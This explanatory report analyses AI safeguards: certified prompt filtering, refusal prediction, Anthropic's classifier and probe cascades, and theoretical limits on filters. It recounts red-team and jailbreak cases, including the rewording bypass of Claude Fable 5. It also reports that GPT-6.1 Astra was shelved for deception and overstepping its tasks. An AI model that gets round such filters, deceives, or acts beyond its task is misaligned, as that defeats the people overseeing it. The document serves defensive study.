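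The guarantee covers only harmful requests that the filter recognises when they are undisguised. With Llama 2 as the filter, the procedure certifiably caught 92% of harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public collection. A small classifier fine-tuned on examples from the same collection reached 100%, but that figure may not carry over to other kinds of request. With d = 20, the two versions correctly passed 97% and 98% of safe prompts. The protection against a short suffix is structural, but it depends on a statistical judgement of what counts as harmful, so the 8% of harmful AdvBench prompts that Llama 2 misjudges can get past it without any disguise.

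Kumar and colleagues extended the method to a block of tokens inserted anywhere in the prompt, and then to single tokens scattered throughout it. The cost rises steeply. For a prompt that is 50 tokens long after the attacker has altered it, the number of texts the filter has to check is as follows:

| What the attacker may add | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A suffix at the end | 4 | 21 |
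| One block anywhere | 148 | 811 |
| Scattered single tokens | 20,876 | about 114 trillion |

A prompt passes only if all its shortened versions pass, so each extra check also adds a chance of blocking a legitimate request. To limit this, Kumar and colleagues trained the small classifier on fragments of safe prompts as well. They also propose faster variants without the certificate, one of which checks a random 30% of the shortened versions and still detects more than 90% of attacked prompts.

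All three versions assume that the attacker only adds tokens. The guarantee does not cover replacing a word, because erasing the new word does not restore the old one. It also does not cover translating the request, spreading it over several messages, wrapping it in a story longer than d tokens (twenty tokens is about fifteen English words), or the ordinary paraphrases that Angell and colleagues tested. Erase-and-check gives certainty about a narrow kind of attack, but it does so with software around the model, and the trained refusal remains as uncertain as before.

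### Two people, one request

Even a model with no randomness and no jailbreaks would receive only text, so training could not teach it to verify who is asking. If a hospital's security engineer and a criminal use the same words to ask for a working exploit against the same server, the model cannot tell them apart.

If the model answers this request with probability a, the criminal gets help with probability a and the engineer gets refused with probability 1 − a. Training can set a to any value, but it cannot lower one kind of error without raising the other. Suppose that of 1,000 people who send the request, 990 are defenders like the engineer and 10 are attackers like the criminal. A perfectly consistent model must either refuse everyone, which turns away 990 defenders, or answer everyone, which helps 10 attackers.

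A failed refusal can do more harm when the model is more capable. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra, if suitably equipped, can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human direction. Defenders want to use the same ability to test their own networks.

People can add an explanation, such as "I have written permission to test this system", and a model may reasonably treat the request differently. But a criminal can type the same sentence, and if a model reliably helps everyone who claims to have permission, attackers will soon include that claim in their prompts. Asking for a letter of authorisation doesn't solve the problem, because a letter is easy to forge.

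Training a model to respect authority does not solve this problem. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command consisting of the company's published rules and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The software can label each message by the channel it came through, so a user who writes "I am the developer" still counts as a user. But the label cannot show whether a user who claims to be a nurse is one.

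A model can sometimes give a useful answer without fully complying or refusing. It can explain how a class of flaw works and how to repair it without writing the exploit, which serves many defenders and gives an attacker less. When the engineer needs the exploit itself, somebody has to check a fact outside the conversation. The service could ask the engineer to prove control of the server by placing a particular file on it, or limit exploit writing to users it has vetted. A developer who has checked a nurse's licence can say so in the instructions to the model, and the model's decision is then as reliable as that check.

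### Can a model predict its own refusals?

If a system could tell in advance which refusals are uncertain, it could send those requests for extra checks. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own refusals. The study used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each in three wordings. A model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new conversation, without the prediction, and an automated classifier recorded whether it refused.

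| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all requests | 95.7% | 93.0% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Requests the model mostly answered | 77.8% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| Requests the model mostly refused | 78.8% | 75.0% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Correct predictions at confidence 5 | 98.3% | 96.4% | 89.8% | 76.3% |
| Share of predictions at confidence 5 | 85.4% | 65.2% | 87.0% | 79.1% |

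The second and third rows cover requests on which the model's behaviour varied. With three wordings, "mostly" generally means two out of three, so someone who knew only the model's usual response to each request would be right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Llama did barely better than that or no better, and the Claude models did somewhat better. Gondil also reports that almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and takes this as a sign that real ambiguity is rare, but the gap comes mostly from the study's design, because three trials can only give rates of 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

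Gondil recommends trusting confident predictions from well-calibrated models and sending the rest to a human reviewer. How well this works depends on the model. For Sonnet 4.5, reviewing the 15% of requests with lower confidence would cover about two-thirds of wrong predictions. For GPT-5.2, reviewing 13% would cover only a fifth of them, and for Llama, reviewing 21% would cover about 6%. Llama was less accurate when most confident than overall.

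If a model confidently and correctly predicts that it will help with a harmful request, the request also never reaches the reviewer. It might be more useful for the system to hold back an answer whenever the model had predicted a refusal. In 60 of Sonnet 4's 63 errors, the model predicted a refusal but then answered. Some of those answers would be harmless because the model had judged the request too strictly, so a reviewer would still have to read them.

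Such a check could catch chance lapses, but it would require a second call to the model for each request. It would probably do less against jailbreaks, which Gondil did not test, because the attacker's wording would be in the prompt for the prediction as well as for the answer. Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8% when Gondil counted only full refusals, because the model often declined part of a request and helped with the rest. Self-prediction is a reasonable extra signal for a model on which someone has measured it, but it is a poor reason to skip other checks.

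### What training can do that a rule cannot

Training is still needed because a rule covers only the cases its author thought of. Suppose an agent under the 500-dollar transfer limit has to pay a 600-dollar bill. Two transfers of 300 dollars would satisfy a rule that checks each transfer separately. A model that has learned what the limit is for may stop and ask before splitting the payment.

OpenAI made this kind of judgment central on 29 October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must understand human intentions and values to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The revision organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human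 agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes a new provision against models getting around restrictions by delegating a task or acting indirectly, which is close to the split payment case.

The document also limits this judgment. A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. The absolute prohibitions and the order of authority did not change.

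The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, reports that current models do not yet fully meet the revised document, according to OpenAI, and that the company is exploring new training methods. In March, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) had presented tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec, which would be unnecessary if training ensured that they did. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. That is a serious weakness if judgment in difficult cases is the main reason for preferring training to rules.

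A decision a month earlier is better evidence of how much weight OpenAI puts on trained behaviour. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was expected to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release over safety concerns from internal testing, and the company confirmed it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

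By then OpenAI already had classifiers, account reviews and usage limits around its models. If it had seen them as a substitute for good training, it could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with them in place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes alignment training, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring as parts of one defence in depth, which means using several imperfect safeguards together.

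The case is better evidence about training in general than about refusals, because the faults that stopped the release were not failures to refuse dangerous requests. Common outer safeguards also catch these faults poorly. A classifier that looks for exploit code is not designed to flag a false statement that a job is finished, and a permission check does not stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has.

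## How do filters around a model work, and what do they add?

Each filter looks only for content that its developer has defined in advance, and blocks it whether or not the model would have refused. The best documented examples are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor.

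Both teams worry most about universal jailbreaks, single ways of prompting that get detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need reliable help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues imagine a 50-step process in which a novice with an unguarded model completes each step 95% of the time, which gives about an 8% chance of finishing. With filters, they assume the novice gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, where the success rate drops to 50%. The average success rate per step is then 77%, and the chance of finishing is about two in a million. Real steps are not independent, and people can ask again after a mistake, so the exact figures mean little, but partial protection at each step does compound over a long process.

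### From written rules to a trained filter

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English. In the chemical weapons version, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The harmless categories include explaining school chemistry and listing common medications. Without the harmless list, the filter would tend to block anything that resembles the forbidden topics.

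Anthropic used a language model without safety training to turn these rules into training examples. The model wrote questions across all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and a second model removed accidental refusals. Software translated and paraphrased the examples and combined them with known jailbreak styles, and another model generated new attacks. Anthropic added harmless text from outside contractors, then fine-tuned language models on the collection to distinguish harmful text from harmless text.

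One of the main things a filter adds to trained refusal is that developers can update it without changing the model it guards. When a new danger appears, they can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filter. Sharma and colleagues had also tried fine-tuning a model against attacks that had succeeded, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code.

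The first generation used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. After each token, the output classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. This let users read an answer as the model wrote it, but the system could stop an answer too late. In a test on about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the filters blocked 96.7%, but in 117 of the blocked attempts the output classifier stopped the answer only after it had revealed something harmful.

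### One request through the newer system

Suppose a toxicology student asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 why nerve agents are so much more poisonous than the pesticides they resemble. As the model processes the question and writes its answer, it computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe, which is a very small classifier, turns these activations into a score. The mention of nerve agents pushes the score above a low threshold, so the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier scores the question and answer together. The score is low because the answer explains biology, so the answer continues. If the student had asked how to make a nerve agent, both scores would probably have been high and the system would have cut off the answer.

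Most requests never reach the larger classifier. In a December 2025 trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges would have been refused.

The larger classifier checks both sides of the conversation because an answer can be ambiguous on its own. An instruction to heat a mixture for an hour could be part of a recipe or a method for making a poison, and the question shows which. The first system to use such an exchange classifier ran the same Haiku-sized model on every prompt and answer, so its safeguards used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers.

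Anthropic introduced the escalation, or cascade, to reduce this use of compute. In its first version, a language model about a third the size of the larger classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% to the larger one. If the larger classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so the best way to save more was to reduce the compute used for screening. Anthropic therefore replaced the small language model with a probe.

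### What the probe computes

For the token at position t, the probe computes

pₜ = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

where ψₜ is the list of activations, W is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products and the constant. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), then turns the total z into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A total of 0 gives 50%, 3 gives 95% and −3 gives 5%.

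The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Training the probe is harder than running it, because each label covers a whole exchange while the probe has to give a score at every token. If a conversation becomes harmful only at the end, its harmless opening is labelled "harmful" too. Cunningham and colleagues first average the totals over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd word cannot raise an alarm. They then weight each position's loss in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ/τ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged total and τ is a constant they set to 1. A position with a total of 3 therefore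 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. As a result, training penalises the probe heavily for a confident alarm in a harmless conversation, but very little for a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful one.

When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

For the student's question, the probe might give a score of 1 and the larger classifier a score of −4. The combined score would be 0.55 − 1.8 = −1.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 22%, so the answer would continue if the threshold were 50%.

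### Comparing the versions

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs, including their own implementation of the 2025 design, by paying outsiders to attack them. Each attacker tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

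| | 2025 design | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade | Probe and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 13 in 695,000 queries | 2 in 226,000 | 5 in 569,000 | 1 in 198,000 |
| Rate per thousand queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 | 0.0088 | 0.0051 |
| Hours to discovery | 27 (average for four attacks that answered all eight questions) | 100 (the one attack that answered all eight) | 33 (average for high-risk vulnerabilities) | 30 (the only high-risk vulnerability) |
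| Computing cost of the safeguards, 2025 design = 100 | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary traffic refused | 0.073% (0.38% in the 2025 paper) | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. The 2025 safeguards added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, while the newest add about 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, while the 0.05% is a share of all queries in a month of traffic. The drop is about a third if the baseline is the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the 2025 design. The newest system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

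The evidence on security comes from very few successful attacks. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate, which is better evidence that judging the whole exchange helps. Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the last two designs, replacing four of the eight questions, giving attackers practice questions with scoring guides, and raising the rewards for attacks that answered every question. The hours are mostly the attackers' own reports and do not measure the same thing in each column, so they cannot be used to rank the designs.

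No one in the bounty programme found an attack that made the two-stage cascade answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. No one in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the newest system either, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because a similar programme had missed the ones in the cascade.

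### Do the layers multiply?

If a model fails to refuse 1% of harmful requests and a filter misses 1%, it is natural to multiply the two and conclude that one request in 10,000 gets through. This is correct only if the failures are independent. The general formula is

P(both fail) = P(refusal fails) × P(filter misses, given that refusal failed)

Suppose a model answers 100 of 10,000 harmful requests, and a filter misses 100 of the same 10,000. If the filter's misses are unrelated to the model's failures, about one request gets past both. But if similar wording causes both to fail, 30 of the filter's misses may be among the 100 requests that the model answers. The filter then misses 30% of those requests, and 30 get past both instead of about one. Testing the filter on its own would not reveal this problem, because it still catches 99% of harmful requests.

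In Sharma and colleagues' first bounty programme, an estimated 183 active participants attacked an early version of the classifiers. The researchers then tested a random tenth of the participants' prompts on systems with different protections. With no safety training, 16% of the attacks succeeded. Trained refusal reduced this to 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The input classifier missed about one in seven of the attacks that got past refusal, and the output classifier missed a quarter of the remainder.

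These miss rates are far above 1%, partly because people had written the prompts to defeat a filtered model. Even so, the two classifiers together reduced successful attacks by a factor of 28, while the model's refusals alone stopped only one in eight. But this early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version with the same rules refused about 1.7% and let even fewer of the attacks succeed, although no one had designed attacks against it.

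The benefit of a second filter also depends on how the developer combines it with the first. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, independently of each other:

| Invented example | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 1% | 1% |
| Two filters, either can block | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two filters, both must flag | 1.99% | 0.01% |

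In a cascade, the second stage receives only the requests that the first stage flags, so it reduces false positives but cannot catch harmful requests that the first stage missed. The designers therefore set a low threshold for the first stage, a probe, so that it escalates a hundred times more traffic than the system finally refuses. The cascade still adds protection beyond the model's trained refusal, because either the model or the filter can stop a harmful answer.

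Some failures affect several layers at once. During the 2025 bounty programme, Anthropic received what looked like a universal jailbreak but was actually a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had raised an alarm. A more accurate classifier would not have prevented this. Attackers also make joint failures more likely by searching for prompts that get past every layer, so each layer's average miss rate is a poor guide to their chances of success.

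### Do probes and classifiers catch different things?

Layers are more useful when they make different mistakes, and some evidence suggests that probes and separate classifiers do. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that several filters gave to about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges. The scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku-based classifier's also stopped more attacks than either filter did alone, and more than a pair of separate classifiers did. The researchers chose each pair's weights using the test data, which inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well.

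A lower correlation does not make the probe and the classifier independent. The probe learned from another Anthropic classifier's labels, so it may have inherited some of that classifier's mistakes. Anthropic argues that a model's activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. This is plausible, but the bounty results cannot confirm it because attackers faced the probe and the classifier together.

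In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested the Iris Cyber Probe from another company, Reflection AI. The probe uses the activations of the company's Beam model and keeps a running memory of earlier tokens. They compared it with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model acting as a text classifier, on long records of agents at work. The records were divided into short stretches that an automated judge had labelled harmful or harmless. With each classifier's threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation records, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful stretches and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

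On short, isolated requests, however, all three text classifiers in the study outperformed the probe when the researchers allowed only a low rate of false positives. This suggests that a system could benefit from both types. But the comparison does not isolate the value of using activations, because Alfano and colleagues had trained the probe on more than a million labelled stretches, while the text classifiers had only written instructions.

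Probes can also fail on inputs that differ from their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that in Google's tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, probes trained on short inputs did not generalise to long ones. An attacker may be able to choose the length of a conversation, so average accuracy on typical traffic is not enough to judge a filter.

Alfano and colleagues also measured how much their probe adds to a model's existing safeguards. They replayed successful attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade had succeeded in 8.27% of its attempts against Beam. By the end of the model's answers, the probe had flagged all but about 7% of these successful attacks. The ones it missed made up 0.56% of all attempts.

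The benefit looks smaller against a persistent attacker. Shade achieved 77 of its 88 harmful goals at least once. For 16 of those 77, the probe missed at least one successful attack. The probe therefore reduced the number of goals achieved by a factor of only about 5, compared with about 15 for successful attempts. Shade also received no feedback from the probe. An attacker who did could adjust and would probably do better.

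### What theory rules out

Testing cannot show that a filter catches everything, and mathematical results suggest that some filters never could. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that check prompts before they reach a model, run much faster than the model, and have no access to its weights. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, the paper constructs a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones.

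The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. A standard example is to compute

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

which means squaring r a total of t times and keeping the remainder after division by n. Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q. As far as anyone knows, a person without p and q has to do the squarings one after another. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut, replacing the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

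With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, for example, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The creator calculates that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and that 2⁴ = 16. With enormous primes and a large t, the creator still finishes quickly, while the solver takes a long time.

In the proof, the solution to such a puzzle is the key to an encrypted harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted text together look like random digits. A language model uses random numbers to pick its words, and here it uses these digits instead to write a prompt that looks innocent. The specially built target model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell these digits from truly random ones unless the cryptographic assumption is false.

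The theorem proves that such a model exists, not that any model in use behaves this way. In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behaviour may be contrived, but reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses turn into real attacks. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the version presented at ICLR, adds that an outside body may have to filter a model it cannot inspect, so its filter should work for every possible model. This is a good argument against a regulator relying only on prompt filters. It applies less to a company that can inspect and test the model it filters.

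Anthropic's newest system falls outside the theorem on prompt filters because its probe uses the model's activations and its larger classifier also judges the answer. Ball and colleagues have a second theorem, about filters on answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, but it assumes that recognising the harm takes more computation than the filter can do. Plain instructions for making a poison don't meet that assumption. Their example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients comes closer to meeting it.

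The 2026 paper concludes that "resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability". This goes further than the proofs, which show only that a much weaker filter without access to the model's internals cannot guarantee safety for every possible model. Filters that use little compute may still work well against the attacks people actually use. Anthropic's probe, for example, takes almost no compute to run, yet nearly matched a Haiku-sized classifier on recorded jailbreaks.

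Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, identify a limit on output filters that more computing power cannot remove. If a model can produce any finite text, an error-free filter exists only if the policy is decidable, because the filter would itself be an algorithm that can always determine whether a text violates the policy, which is what decidability requires. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a file is not, because no algorithm can predict the behaviour of every possible program.

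If a policy is undecidable, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, but those texts may be so rare that the filter almost never errs in practice. Amer and colleagues note that their theorem sets no minimum average error rate. If answers have a maximum length, the number of possible texts is finite, so an exact filter exists in principle, though it may be impractical to build.

Experiments so far do not establish a practical minimum either. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) gave filters around various models increasing numbers of queries. The rate of harmful answers fell but levelled off above zero. However, they identified harm by keywords, which can keep flagging harmless answers no matter how good the filter is.

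Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy defined by the meaning or effect of a text should state a tolerated error rate for a given pattern of use and kind of attacker, instead of demanding that the system never produce forbidden text. Other parts of the system can sometimes enforce a rule exactly. Software that checks each action of a running program before it happens can reliably block a listed action, such as deleting a file, because it does not have to predict from the program's text what the program will do.

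## What happened when Claude Fable 5's safeguards were bypassed?

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 because of a reported way to bypass its filters, and Anthropic took the model offline for almost three weeks. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. The repair made the filters block more legitimate work.

### One model in two forms

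On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong filters. Claude Mythos 5 ran without the cybersecurity filters and was open at first only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software.

Anthropic said in its launch post that Fable 5's classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notifies the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and in its early data, fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

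A fallback serves a legitimate user better than a refusal, because Opus 4.8 can still give a useful answer. It also makes the outcome depend on Opus 4.8's own safeguards. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, notes that in Anthropic's attack tests of a later version, Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. This limits the danger, since an attacker who bypasses a weaker model's safeguards gets weaker help.

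Anthropic also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. As an invented example, suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1, and nearly all harmful requests score above 0.7. A developer could block everything above 0.7, or lower the threshold to 0.4 and treat the scores in between as a margin. If an attacker then finds a wording that lowers every score by 0.2, a request that scored 0.5 drops to 0.3 and gets through. A harmful request that scored 0.8 drops only to 0.6, so the classifier still blocks it. The jailbreak therefore mostly unlocks requests within the margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

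After the model's return in July, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, smuggling out stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
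| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

In high-risk work, legitimate and malicious users can send identical requests, as with the hospital's engineer and the criminal. Anthropic addresses this by vetting organisations before giving them a model without the relevant filter.

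### From a report to an export ban

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, bypassed the safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave the model open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but did closely related work when the researchers reworded the request. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

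Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem on Thursday 11 June. Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already tense. Some weeks earlier, the administration had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to a Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without needing the threat. If the White House's description of the organisation is right, vetting had failed at least once.

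The two sides give different accounts of what the government asked for next. The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports both this account and that of a source familiar with Anthropic, who said the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) puts the call setting that deadline at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, but also quotes an official who said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a source close to the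 company said it never refused to fix anything. Most of these sources are anonymous and all had an interest in the story, so whether Amodei refused remains in dispute.

The written order is better documented. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. He warned of criminal and civil penalties and cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Nolan describes the order as the first time the US has used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

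Lutnick's order banned foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not Americans. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. A service can enforce a rule about who may use a model only as precisely as it can identify its users.

### How serious was the bypass?

The government's case rested on what Fable 5 could do once someone got past the filters. Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Another official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a further worry that a Chinese group had obtained Mythos, though Semafor could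 not establish which group or how. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

Anthropic responded by testing what the researchers had gained from the bypass. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

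The comparison is strong evidence about the particular flaws in Amazon's report, although it comes from the company whose product was at stake. It is less informative about the technique, because weaker models can often find known and planted flaws, and a test built on such flaws cannot distinguish Fable 5 from other models. The government cared most about whether the same wording would have led Fable 5 to a flaw that no other model can find, which the comparison does not show.

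Moussouris objected that the safeguards had not been bypassed. The model had helped to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, which is what defenders do. The researchers needed several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts. She argued that no company could remove this ability without making its model worse at repairing software, and that attackers would soon have equally capable foreign and open models. Moussouris sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department and helped renegotiate an international agreement whose controls on "intrusion software" had accidentally covered defensive work. Techzine reports that more than a hundred security experts asked the government to lift its controls. Their letter is evidence of how much defenders value such models, but not of what the Amazon report contained, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert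 who had read it.

Whether this was a jailbreak depends partly on the definition. The researchers got Fable 5 to do something close to what it had just refused, which usually counts as one. But Anthropic had set the safeguards to block requests well short of the harm it wanted to prevent, and it says the incident fell within that safety margin. In the invented scores above, this would be the request that dropped from 0.5 to 0.3. A filter can therefore miss a request it was meant to block without anyone gaining a dangerous ability, and Moussouris's objection is best read as a claim about danger.

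Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry, because every known safeguard has such gaps. The limits on filters and training described earlier support that premise, but they do not settle how strong a model may be before a narrow gap becomes unacceptable. Anthropic itself had kept Mythos-class models from the public until it judged its filters good enough.

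### The repair and its price

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

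The 99% figure applies to one technique, not to harmful requests in general, and an attacker who keeps trying could still succeed. Anthropic replies that in the few remaining cases the answer may lack the detail an attacker would need, so an attempt counted as a success may be of little use to the attacker.

Moussouris had predicted that any repair would make the model less useful for defence, and she was at least partly right. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, both of which it lists as benign uses, but it gave no figure. The company had considered the original gap harmless, but it closed the gap and regained permission to offer the model.

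### A scale for severity

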